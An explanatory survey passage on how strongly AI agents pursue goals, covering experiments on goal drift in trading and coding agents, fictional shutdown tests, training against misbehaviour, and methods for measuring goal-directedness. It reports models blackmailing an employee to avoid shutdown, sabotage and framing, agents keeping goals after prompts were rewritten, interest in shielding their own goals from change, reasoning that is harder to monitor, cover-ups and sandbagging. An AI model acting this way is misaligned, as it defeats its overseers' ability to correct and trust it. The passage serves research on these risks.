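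In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary goal until the fund reached a target size, then notice that the fund had reached it, switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, with pressure added, it scored 0.72 on a separate measure of failing to sell the old stocks. It always stated its goal correctly when the researchers asked at the end of each run, so asking alone would not have revealed the problem.

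Arike and colleagues tested several possible causes of the drift. Most agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the detour with one token repeated to the same length, so the instruction's distance back in the input doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they kept the portfolio and the system prompt but deleted the rest of the agent's history, drift no longer grew with the length of the detour, so the difficulty of rearranging a large portfolio probably isn't the main cause either. The most likely cause is that agents continue the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with meaningless strings, agents performed worse the more strings there were, though most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant.

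Pre-training favours continuing patterns, because documents usually carry on as they began. As a toy example, suppose the instruction adds 5 to the log-odds that the agent acts on its goal, and each earlier quarter spent on the other goal subtracts 0.1. The agent would follow its goal 97 per cent of the time after 16 such quarters, but only 20 per cent of the time after 64. A more forceful instruction, worth 7, would raise the figure after 64 quarters to 65 per cent. Deleting the history would raise it to over 99 per cent, even with the original instruction.

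### Newer models and inherited drift

More recent models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters when given a forcefully worded instruction to maximise profit.

The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter detour and ten further quarters before handing over. Only GPT-5.1 then reliably corrected the portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.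 A company could easily recreate these conditions by using a cheap model for routine work and passing the whole record to a better one when the task became difficult.

Herd's case for readable goals relies on people being able to redirect an agent by rewriting its goal, which Menon and colleagues also tested. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed its system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the Claude version that reasons first usually switched. The researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, and a new message announcing it might have worked better. But a developer updating a running agent's standing instructions could also change the prompt without announcing it.

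A low drift score does not always mean that an agent behaved well. In a hospital version of the test, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while other messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, so one who waited five steps had a 67 per cent chance of dying. Most of the newer models kept fairly well to the stated goal of putting insured patients first, though few people would call the result good behaviour.

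Values from training can also override an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row with a rule in the system prompt and arguments against it in code comments. One rule required agents to send user records to an analytics system without anonymising them, under an agreement that permitted this. GPT-5 mini always followed this rule until the researchers added comments about privacy, then broke it almost every time. Another rule required it to skip a repeated security check to save time. When the comments favoured security, it obeyed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task.

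The same model rarely broke rules that protected privacy or security, whatever the comments contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar imbalance in two of the three pairs of values tested. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite on privacy, exposing user records after complaints in the comments that anonymised data was less useful.

GPT-5 mini may have been right to protect the records. According to the most severe comments, auditors had found a critical violation and a ban was "effective immediately". A careful employee might also have stopped sending the data, though they would probably have asked someone. But anyone who can edit the code can invent such a notice, and Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a model's good values to make it ignore legitimate instructions. Their codebases were small and their rules forced a choice between two options, so the rates may not carry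 over to ordinary programming.

These experiments suggest some simple remedies. Operators can spell out what the goal requires, including what to do with work already done, and can check an agent's actions instead of asking about its goal. They can also restart a long task from the instructions and a short summary instead of the full history. A summary can leave out details the agent needs, as it did with the purchasing agent's delivery dates, but it gives the agent far fewer bad examples to copy.

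### When an agent asks what its goal is for

An agent can drift from its goal without considering whether to change it. Herd worries about an agent that does consider it, because an agent that habitually checks what its subgoals are for could come to ask why it follows requests at all. In 2025 he imagined this happening to SuperClaude, a future agent that works through long problems about as well as a focused person. SuperClaude is kind and honest, and training has left no hidden objective in its weights.

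After sorting real product reviews from fake ones, for example, SuperClaude would recall that the user wanted a comparison, and would usually finish and deliver it. But if it then reasoned about why it serves users, nothing in its input would fully answer that question. It might conclude that being helpful had only meant following earlier text in its input, and that it could write such text itself. It might decide that avoiding harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. If a scaffold kept inserting the goal into its reasoning, it might even regard the insertions as "attempted mind control".

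Herd gives two main reasons to expect agents to examine their goals. First, an agent that misunderstands its goal will probably fail at it, so examining the goal is useful. Second, developers already train agents to examine subgoals and users' intentions, and there is no clear line between that and examining why the agent serves users at all. Long reasoning also brings in imagined situations, such as what the agent's values would require if it ran the world. Training has never tested the agent's dispositions in such situations, and they might apply in ways nobody intended.

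Training on long tasks penalises an agent for changing its goals, since an agent sent to fetch coffee fails if it decides to do something else. But Herd argues that this penalty works only while the behaviour still occurs. Once a model has stopped changing its goals in training, there is nothing left to penalise, so its inhibition against changing them may be barely strong enough for the training tasks. A new situation that gave the agent more reason to reconsider its goals could overcome that inhibition.

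Another reply is that a kind agent would choose kind goals, just as a kind ten-year-old rarely grows up to be cruel. Herd thinks the comparison is unreliable, because people have brain mechanisms for empathy that keep working while they think, and language models lack them. His objection seems hasty. The weights that make a model considerate also produce every step of its reasoning, so its good dispositions continue to influence it when it reflects. They could still lead it to odd conclusions in an unfamiliar situation, and this part of Herd's worry is the hardest to dismiss. Herd is unsure how such reasoning would end, and thinks an agent might conclude that it has no ultimate goal and carry on as before.

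Memory can make a rare conclusion affect much more of an agent's work. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 tasks a year, and on each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reasoning its way to a harmful reading of its purpose. Without memory, that reading disappears at the end of the task and affects 0.01 per cent of tasks on average. If the agent instead saves the reading and acts on it from then on, it has a 39 per cent chance of adopting it at some point in the year. Across many such agents, the harmful reading would affect about 21 per cent of the year's tasks.

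An agent that had settled on an interpretation of its goal would also have the reason Bostrom gives for protecting it from change. Herd once hoped this would help people, because an agent might decide early on to preserve its goal of following instructions. He now thinks an agent would probably want to work out which of its goals mattered most before making any of them permanent, and that this could start the reasoning he worries about.

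There is little direct evidence on this. The closest experiment Herd found was in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), where Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models from the GPT-4 period moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served. This skill is useful on any long task, and it is one way an agent might come to question its main goal. But the experiment did not test what happens when a model questions that goal.

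The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In long conversations, some versions of GPT-4o began to claim to be conscious and to want to survive. By March 2025, a moderator of the forum LessWrong was seeing 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by these or similar conversations. However, users' questions had prompted the models to talk about themselves, and a model playing a role can produce the same words. Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 at length about its goals. It could follow most of his arguments but needed a lot of prodding, though at one point, with little prompting, it expressed interest in preventing its own goals from shifting.

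The trading experiments offer some indirect evidence on the other side, because models that reasoned before acting usually kept to their goals better than models that didn't. But their reasoning was about which stocks to sell, over a few dozen steps, and the task gave them little occasion to reason about why they should obey the system prompt.

As a precaution, developers could have a separate model review anything an agent tries to save to memory. This would catch a new reading of the goal before it became permanent, if the agent wrote it down in a recognisable form. Developers could also provoke such reinterpretation during training and correct it, but they would need to avoid making the agent worse at working out what users mean. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning would help too, though it is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports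 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, whose work Lindsey describes, is therefore developing ways to monitor the network's internal activity directly.

### Training a written standard into the network

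If an agent may one day ask what its purpose is, developers can try to give it a good answer in advance. Anthropic tries to do this in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its general models. The company wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, uses it in training, and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character. But it concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

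*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to narrow that gap, starting from a known failure in fictional tests. In one test, an agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair, reasoning that they couldn't serve American interests once they were shut down. These models took the stated goal in their prompt very seriously, but they violated the broader standard that their developers had tried to train into them.

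The researchers trace most of the problem to gaps in the safety training for Claude 4, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

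The obvious fix, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, worked surprisingly badly. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
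| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the model never practises turning down a chance to blackmail someone. Even so, training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

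Training a model on cases like those in a test also makes the test less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never committed blackmail in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

A likely explanation is that examples of good behaviour fit too many rules. The household robot, for instance, might learn to keep children indoors instead of safe. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour eliminates some of these rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that written material can resolve this ambiguity. They trained models on documents about a written specification of their values, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification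 the documents had discussed. This resembles Herd's idea of selecting a system's goals from its learned knowledge, although here the selection still happens through training.

Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar approach with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Although none of the stories targeted the tests, together with the documents they cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent of runs. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the researchers expect more data to reduce the rate further.

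The model also learned about Claude's values more completely than it adopted them. It gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 did too, to some extent. A model can therefore know what a standard requires and still not follow it.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. If a developer uses documents to teach a model honesty and then rewards it for writing programs that only appear to work, the model may also learn to seek reward.

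Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

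The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but even the best available method can fail in many situations. Lindsey's team spends much of its time investigating failures, which might make the problem look worse than it is. But the tests in *Teaching Claude Why* cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and real agents meet situations that no one thought to test.

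### What explicit goals leave to the network

Explicit goals save developers a great deal of work, because one general disposition to follow instructions replaces a separate trained goal for every task. But developers have to make that disposition hold up over a long history of contrary examples, against messages that appeal to the model's other values, and perhaps against the agent's own reflections. They also have to limit it, since an agent that did exactly what its prompt required might blackmail Kyle or leave an uninsured patient to die.

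The network problem is therefore narrower with explicit goals, but a failure can spread further, because a flaw in how a model follows instructions can affect everything people ask it to do, whereas a flaw in a goal trained for one task affects only that task. The evidence so far suggests that models follow instructions well enough for many short tasks and are improving, as the results for GPT-5.1 indicate. They do not yet follow instructions dependably enough for a well-written goal to replace work on the network.

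A written goal makes failures easier to detect. Arike and colleagues could measure drift because the system prompt specified which stocks an agent should buy. If a model has picked up an unwritten goal in training, researchers have no such standard and must infer from its behaviour what it is pursuing and how strongly.

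## How goal-directedness is measured

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how strongly it pursues a goal. Suppose a purchasing agent pays $9 a ream for paper when another supplier charges $8. It may not have had the search skills to find the cheaper supplier, or it may have given up after checking one website. We can't tell which from the price. Success can also mislead, because an agent that always orders from the first supplier it finds looks careful whenever that supplier happens to be the cheapest.

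### Comparing a model with its own abilities

A team mostly from Google DeepMind, which included Rohin Shah, tried to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given the model's abilities − random return)

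The return is the model's average score on a task, and the random return is the average score of a program that picks its actions at random.

In one of their tasks, the score is the height of a tower of two blocks. To take some invented numbers, suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, that a model's towers average 16.2 cm, and that its measuring skills would allow 17 cm. Then

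GD = (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6

The model achieves 60 per cent of the improvement over chance that it is capable of. Another model that also averaged 16.2 cm because it measures badly and can't do any better would score 1. A score of 0 means a model does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

Nobody can observe the 17 cm directly. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by giving models each part of a job separately.

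| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
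| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error to 0.4 cm, and averaging 16 halves it again to 0.2 cm. A model can therefore always improve its estimate by measuring more, but each extra measurement helps less.

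To test how well a model could measure, the researchers asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then took a set of blocks, added one of the recorded errors to each true height, and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The best return in the formula is the average height of the resulting towers over 10,000 rounds. The model would achieve this average if it measured each block as carefully during the full task as it did when measuring was its only task.

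### What the block-stacking study found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and on each part of a task separately, with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

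Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It then added "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers.

Taking fewer measurements is sometimes reasonable. Choosing the two tallest blocks requires less precision than stating a height, because a clearly short block needs only one measurement. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once, and it built the tallest possible tower. But most models' final towers were shorter than their abilities allowed, so they generally seem to have stopped measuring too early.

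A more ordinary explanation would be that models perform worse as their input gets longer. The researchers tested this with the Gemini models by leading them through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The input was at least as long as in the full task, but the models generally did better, so length can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed that a model can have a strong ability and still not use it fully. They were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores. Models kept roughly the same ranking across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a general property of a model, although eight models in one toy world are weak evidence for that.

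The scores depend on assuming that models perform closer to their full ability on short tasks than on long ones. If a model underperforms equally on both, its estimated ability will be too low and its score too high. In the tower example, if a model measured carelessly when asked for a single height, its estimated best could fall from 17 to 16.2 cm, which would raise its score from 0.6 to 1.

The study measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained them to keep answers short or to finish quickly, and either tendency would work against taking a tenth measurement. A goal-directed model could therefore score low because a trained tendency outweighed the stated goal.

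### Whether the scores still matter

All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones on the same test. The researcher Thomas Kwa called the test "mostly saturated already" in a forum post, *GDM paper*, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and even GPT-4 scored over 70. The test may therefore be unable to show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Kwa added that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and only if performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole.

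That criticism is fair, but a score near 1 with five blocks doesn't imply a score near 1 on a week-long job. Few such jobs divide neatly enough for anyone to calculate the best possible result. Kwa thought the measure could still help detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), because an unexpectedly low score would be a warning sign. But it would miss a model that did equally badly on the separate parts, for the same reason it misses a uniformly lazy one.

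Everitt and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it build better towers, though not as good as its abilities allowed, and that telling it its answer didn't matter made them worse. Later studies have looked for unused ability in simpler ways. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten messages like these on five models of about the same age. Discouraging messages reliably reduced effort and performance, as judged by another model, while encouraging ones had mixed effects.

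Newer models also seem to perform below their full ability. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations. Some prompts stressed the importance of doing well. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know which prompt had produced which text, preferred the texts from those prompts 77 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Promising to fund an outcome that the model had ranked highly made almost no difference, with a win rate of 51 per cent. The judges may partly have rewarded length, since models urged to do well wrote incident reports that were 66 words longer on average. The experiment also didn't estimate the best each model could do, so it shows that models had ability to spare but not how much.

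Some evidence suggests that agents still gather too little information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two partners, but they usually committed to one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse partner. Here too, without a separate test of whether the agents knew how to compare partners, the result could reflect a lack of skill or a failure to use it. According to *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), leading models do most of their scanning and measuring at the start of a task, but some do far more than others.

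### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and three co-authors, one of them Everitt, had earlier turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formal measure. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. It starts from a guess at the system's utility function, *U*, which gives each outcome a number. The guess then has to become a prediction, and for a single choice the probability of action *a* is

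*p*(*a*) = e^(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*b*))

Here *U*(*a*) is the average utility that follows from action *a*, and the sum covers every available action *b*. β measures how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always chooses the best action. Apart from that, the formula makes the predicted behaviour as random as possible, so that it adds no assumptions beyond the goal.

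The score is the improvement over blind guessing when β has the value that fits best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln *p*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *a* is the action the system actually took and *n* is the number of actions it could have taken. For a series of choices, the improvements add up.

MacDermott's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative and the cheese's position predicts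 its behaviour equally well.

This measure doesn't adjust for ability, a criticism Everitt and colleagues later made of earlier work in general. Suppose the mouse has a poor sense of smell and could never do better than 80 per cent. Its score would still be 0.19, whereas the later formula would give it 1 because it does as well as its sense of smell allows. The older measure is more useful when nobody knows the goal, because a computer can search a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best.

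The calculation needs a record of the system's choices or a description of how it chooses in each situation, a utility function or a class of them to test, and a way to try out other behaviour in the same environment. These are easy to get in a toy world but hard to get for a company's purchasing agent. The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function *U* covers. If *U* could depend on the exact words a language model writes, any model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score for "wanting" to write those words. A useful test of the purchasing agent would use outcomes such as the price and the delivery date.

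MacDermott and co-authors tested agents in a small grid world with a cliff and wind. When they enlarged the target area from one square to several, the score for the true goal fell even though the agents pursued it perfectly, because more ways of moving would have reached the target by accident. The score stayed high when a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal instead. The network found a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, which predicted the agents' moves better than the goal they had optimised.

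In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera propose a test that takes less computation, for cases where the goal is unknown. They ask whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which give points in only a few situations. They have tried it only in toy environments.

### Looking inside the network

An agent that fails might be pursuing something else, might have misread its surroundings or might be unable to plan a route. Arghal and colleagues point out that an outside observer can hardly distinguish these cases from behaviour alone. In their grid experiment, where a useless key distracted an agent, they tried to distinguish them by combining the agent's moves with readings from its network.

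The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes, which a standard search algorithm can calculate exactly. The agent made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to full mazes. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. The agent therefore seems to have responded to the layout of each grid rather than followed a habit such as always preferring to go right.

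Arghal and colleagues then compared the same moves with the best moves on the blurred map their probes had recovered from the network. More walls made the true grid harder to navigate and the map worse at explaining the agent's errors.

| Density of walls | Moves that were right on the true grid | Moves that were right on the recovered map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
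| 0 (open) | 100% | 95% | – |
| 0.2 | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 (maze) | 67% | 66% | 37% |

In fairly open grids, the map accounts for most of the errors, which suggests that the agent was aiming for the target but had misjudged where things were. The evidence from mazes is much weaker. There, the map matched 37 per cent of the wrong moves, not far above the 25 per cent expected if it pointed in one of four directions at random. Overall, the true grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the map did, at 87 per cent against 83 per cent.

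The researchers also looked for plans by training another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity at a single moment. The probe had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Before the agent had reasoned about its move, the best probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

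After the agent had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, but it became worse at predicting five or more moves. The share of squares that the recovered map got right also fell, from about 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's representations from the general layout towards the immediate choice.

These results are consistent with planning but don't establish it. Moves in a grid often repeat, so a probe that detected only a general direction could beat random guessing over five moves. The agent has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, which makes that move easier to read. It is also unclear whether the agent uses this information, or the map, to choose its moves.

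### Whether an objective measurement is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better tools would settle the matter, because every measurement depends on someone's choice of goals and a model of the agent. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse determined to reach the black hole then behaves like one that wanders at random. They accept that adjusting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help with such cases. Here, though, the best return equals the random return, so the GD formula would divide zero by zero. An undefined result seems right, since the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal.

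Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. A mouse that walks away from cheese while another mouse watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other is likely to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A measure that treats everything except the agent as fixed could badly misjudge a purchasing agent that bargains with a supplier's agent.

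Rajcic and Søgaard also expect goals to be hard to detect from a network's internals, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, Arghal and colleagues did recover information about a network's target from its activity while it worked on a problem, so failing to find a goal in raw weights doesn't show that other methods would fail.

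In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame". The frame specifies where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The best reply to this argument is that a measurement does depend on the observer's choices but can still be useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains what the system does.

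Speed also depends on a reference frame, but that doesn't make it subjective. A passenger walking through a train might move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both measurements are correct. The comparison with agency is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame for agency mathematically or given rules for converting between frames.

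For alignment, a relative measurement can often answer the practical question. A company can test whether "get the lowest price" or "finish the order quickly" better predicts what its purchasing agent does by creating cases where the cheapest supplier takes longer to find. It doesn't need to know everything the agent could be said to want. Two observers who agree on those goals and cases should get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use of measures if researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions hold. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, but researchers would still have to decide which patterns in a simulation count as persistence.

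This reply still leaves researchers to choose which goals to compare. MacDermott and co-authors warn that a system can score low on every outcome the researchers thought to measure while strongly pursuing one they left out. An agent that chose suppliers for some reason unrelated to price or speed would look almost aimless in the company's test.

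## Whether capable agents must maximise a utility function

Measurements of goal-directedness apply to one system at a time. According to an older, more general argument in AI alignment, every sufficiently capable agent will behave as an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its developers trained it to do. If this is right, researchers can know something important about advanced AI before anyone builds it, and Bostrom's agent that never stops recounting its 32 paperclips is a fair model of such AI.

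Supporters call this the coherence argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can lead an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility into a sure loss, by offering it the right series of trades.
2. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. Therefore, capable agents maximise expected utility.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, later developed it. The conclusion is only about behaviour, so an agent could satisfy it without storing a utility function or calculating an average, as long as it made the same choices as a system that did both. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), rejects both premises as they stand but thinks weaker versions may be worth keeping.

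### From consistent preferences to a utility function

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Expected utility replaces the money with numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. Someone who needs their last £4 for the bus home might assign a utility of −15 to losing it and 10 to winning. The expected utility of the bet is then −2.5, so they would be right to refuse it.

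In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit this pattern if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. In the table, an option can be a definite outcome or a gamble.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
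| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead |

The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose an agent buying paper likes delivery on Thursday best, which we give a utility of 1, and delivery on Monday least, which we give a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain Friday delivery and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Thursday and a 10 per cent chance of Monday, Friday has a utility of 0.9. Continuity ensures that some gamble between Thursday and Monday is as good to the agent as Friday, and independence ensures that 0.9 is still the right number when Friday is only one possible result of a larger gamble.

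Money pumps connect the theorem, which doesn't mention trades or losses, to premise 1. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off overall. A standard example, from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), is an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and $3, and will pay a cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, paying a cent each time. It then has its apple back but is three cents poorer, and after a hundred rounds it has no money left.

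Competition could eliminate agents like this. Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI Safety* that competition may favour agents that act as though they maximised an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion of the argument rules nothing out. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Now define a utility function over whole histories of the world:

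*U*(history) = 1 for the history that actually happened, and 0 for every other

A robot can always be described as maximising expected utility, because we can define a utility function that rates whatever it does highest. We can do the same for a chess champion or a stone. Knowing only that a future AI will maximise some utility function therefore doesn't let us predict anything it will do.

If utility can depend on every detail of history, even the agent that lost its $3 counts as a maximiser. Bales points out that such a trader might value a quince at one o'clock more than an apple at one o'clock, a pear at two more than a quince at two, and so on. In that case, it paid a fair price for what it valued at each moment, and nobody exploited it. This affects premise 1 as well as the conclusion, because when utility is defined this broadly, every agent is a maximiser and none can be exploited.

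The usual reply is that the theorem does rule out some behaviour once we restrict what the utility function can depend on. If the trader cares only about the fruit and money it has at the end of the day, and prefers more money to less, then finishing with the same apple and $3 less is a loss. An observer who saw this could conclude that the trader was not maximising a utility function of that kind.

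AI Impacts uses a similar restriction to argue that agents will face some pressure to become coherent. Suppose an agent sometimes pays 15 blue balls for a red ball and sometimes sells one for 10. It loses five blue balls each time it buys at the high price and sells at the low one. If the agent or its developers noticed, the natural fix would be to settle on a single price of about 12. That would be unlikely to give the agent a new desire to twitch on the floor, so it would end up pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less waste. But according to AI Impacts, someone has to detect the inconsistency, the losses have to be large enough to be worth fixing, and the agent or its developers must be able to change its preferences. The pressure could often be too weak to matter.

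Restricting the utility function also requires an assumption about what the AI cares about, which the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Bales gives the example of a system that gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. It would have reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. A system that cared only about winning this afternoon's game would have far fewer reasons to do either, although both systems maximise expected utility, so the goal matters most for safety. Bales suggests that once researchers know enough about an AI's likely goals to make expected utility theory informative, they may learn more from that knowledge than from the theory.

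### Options an agent can't rank

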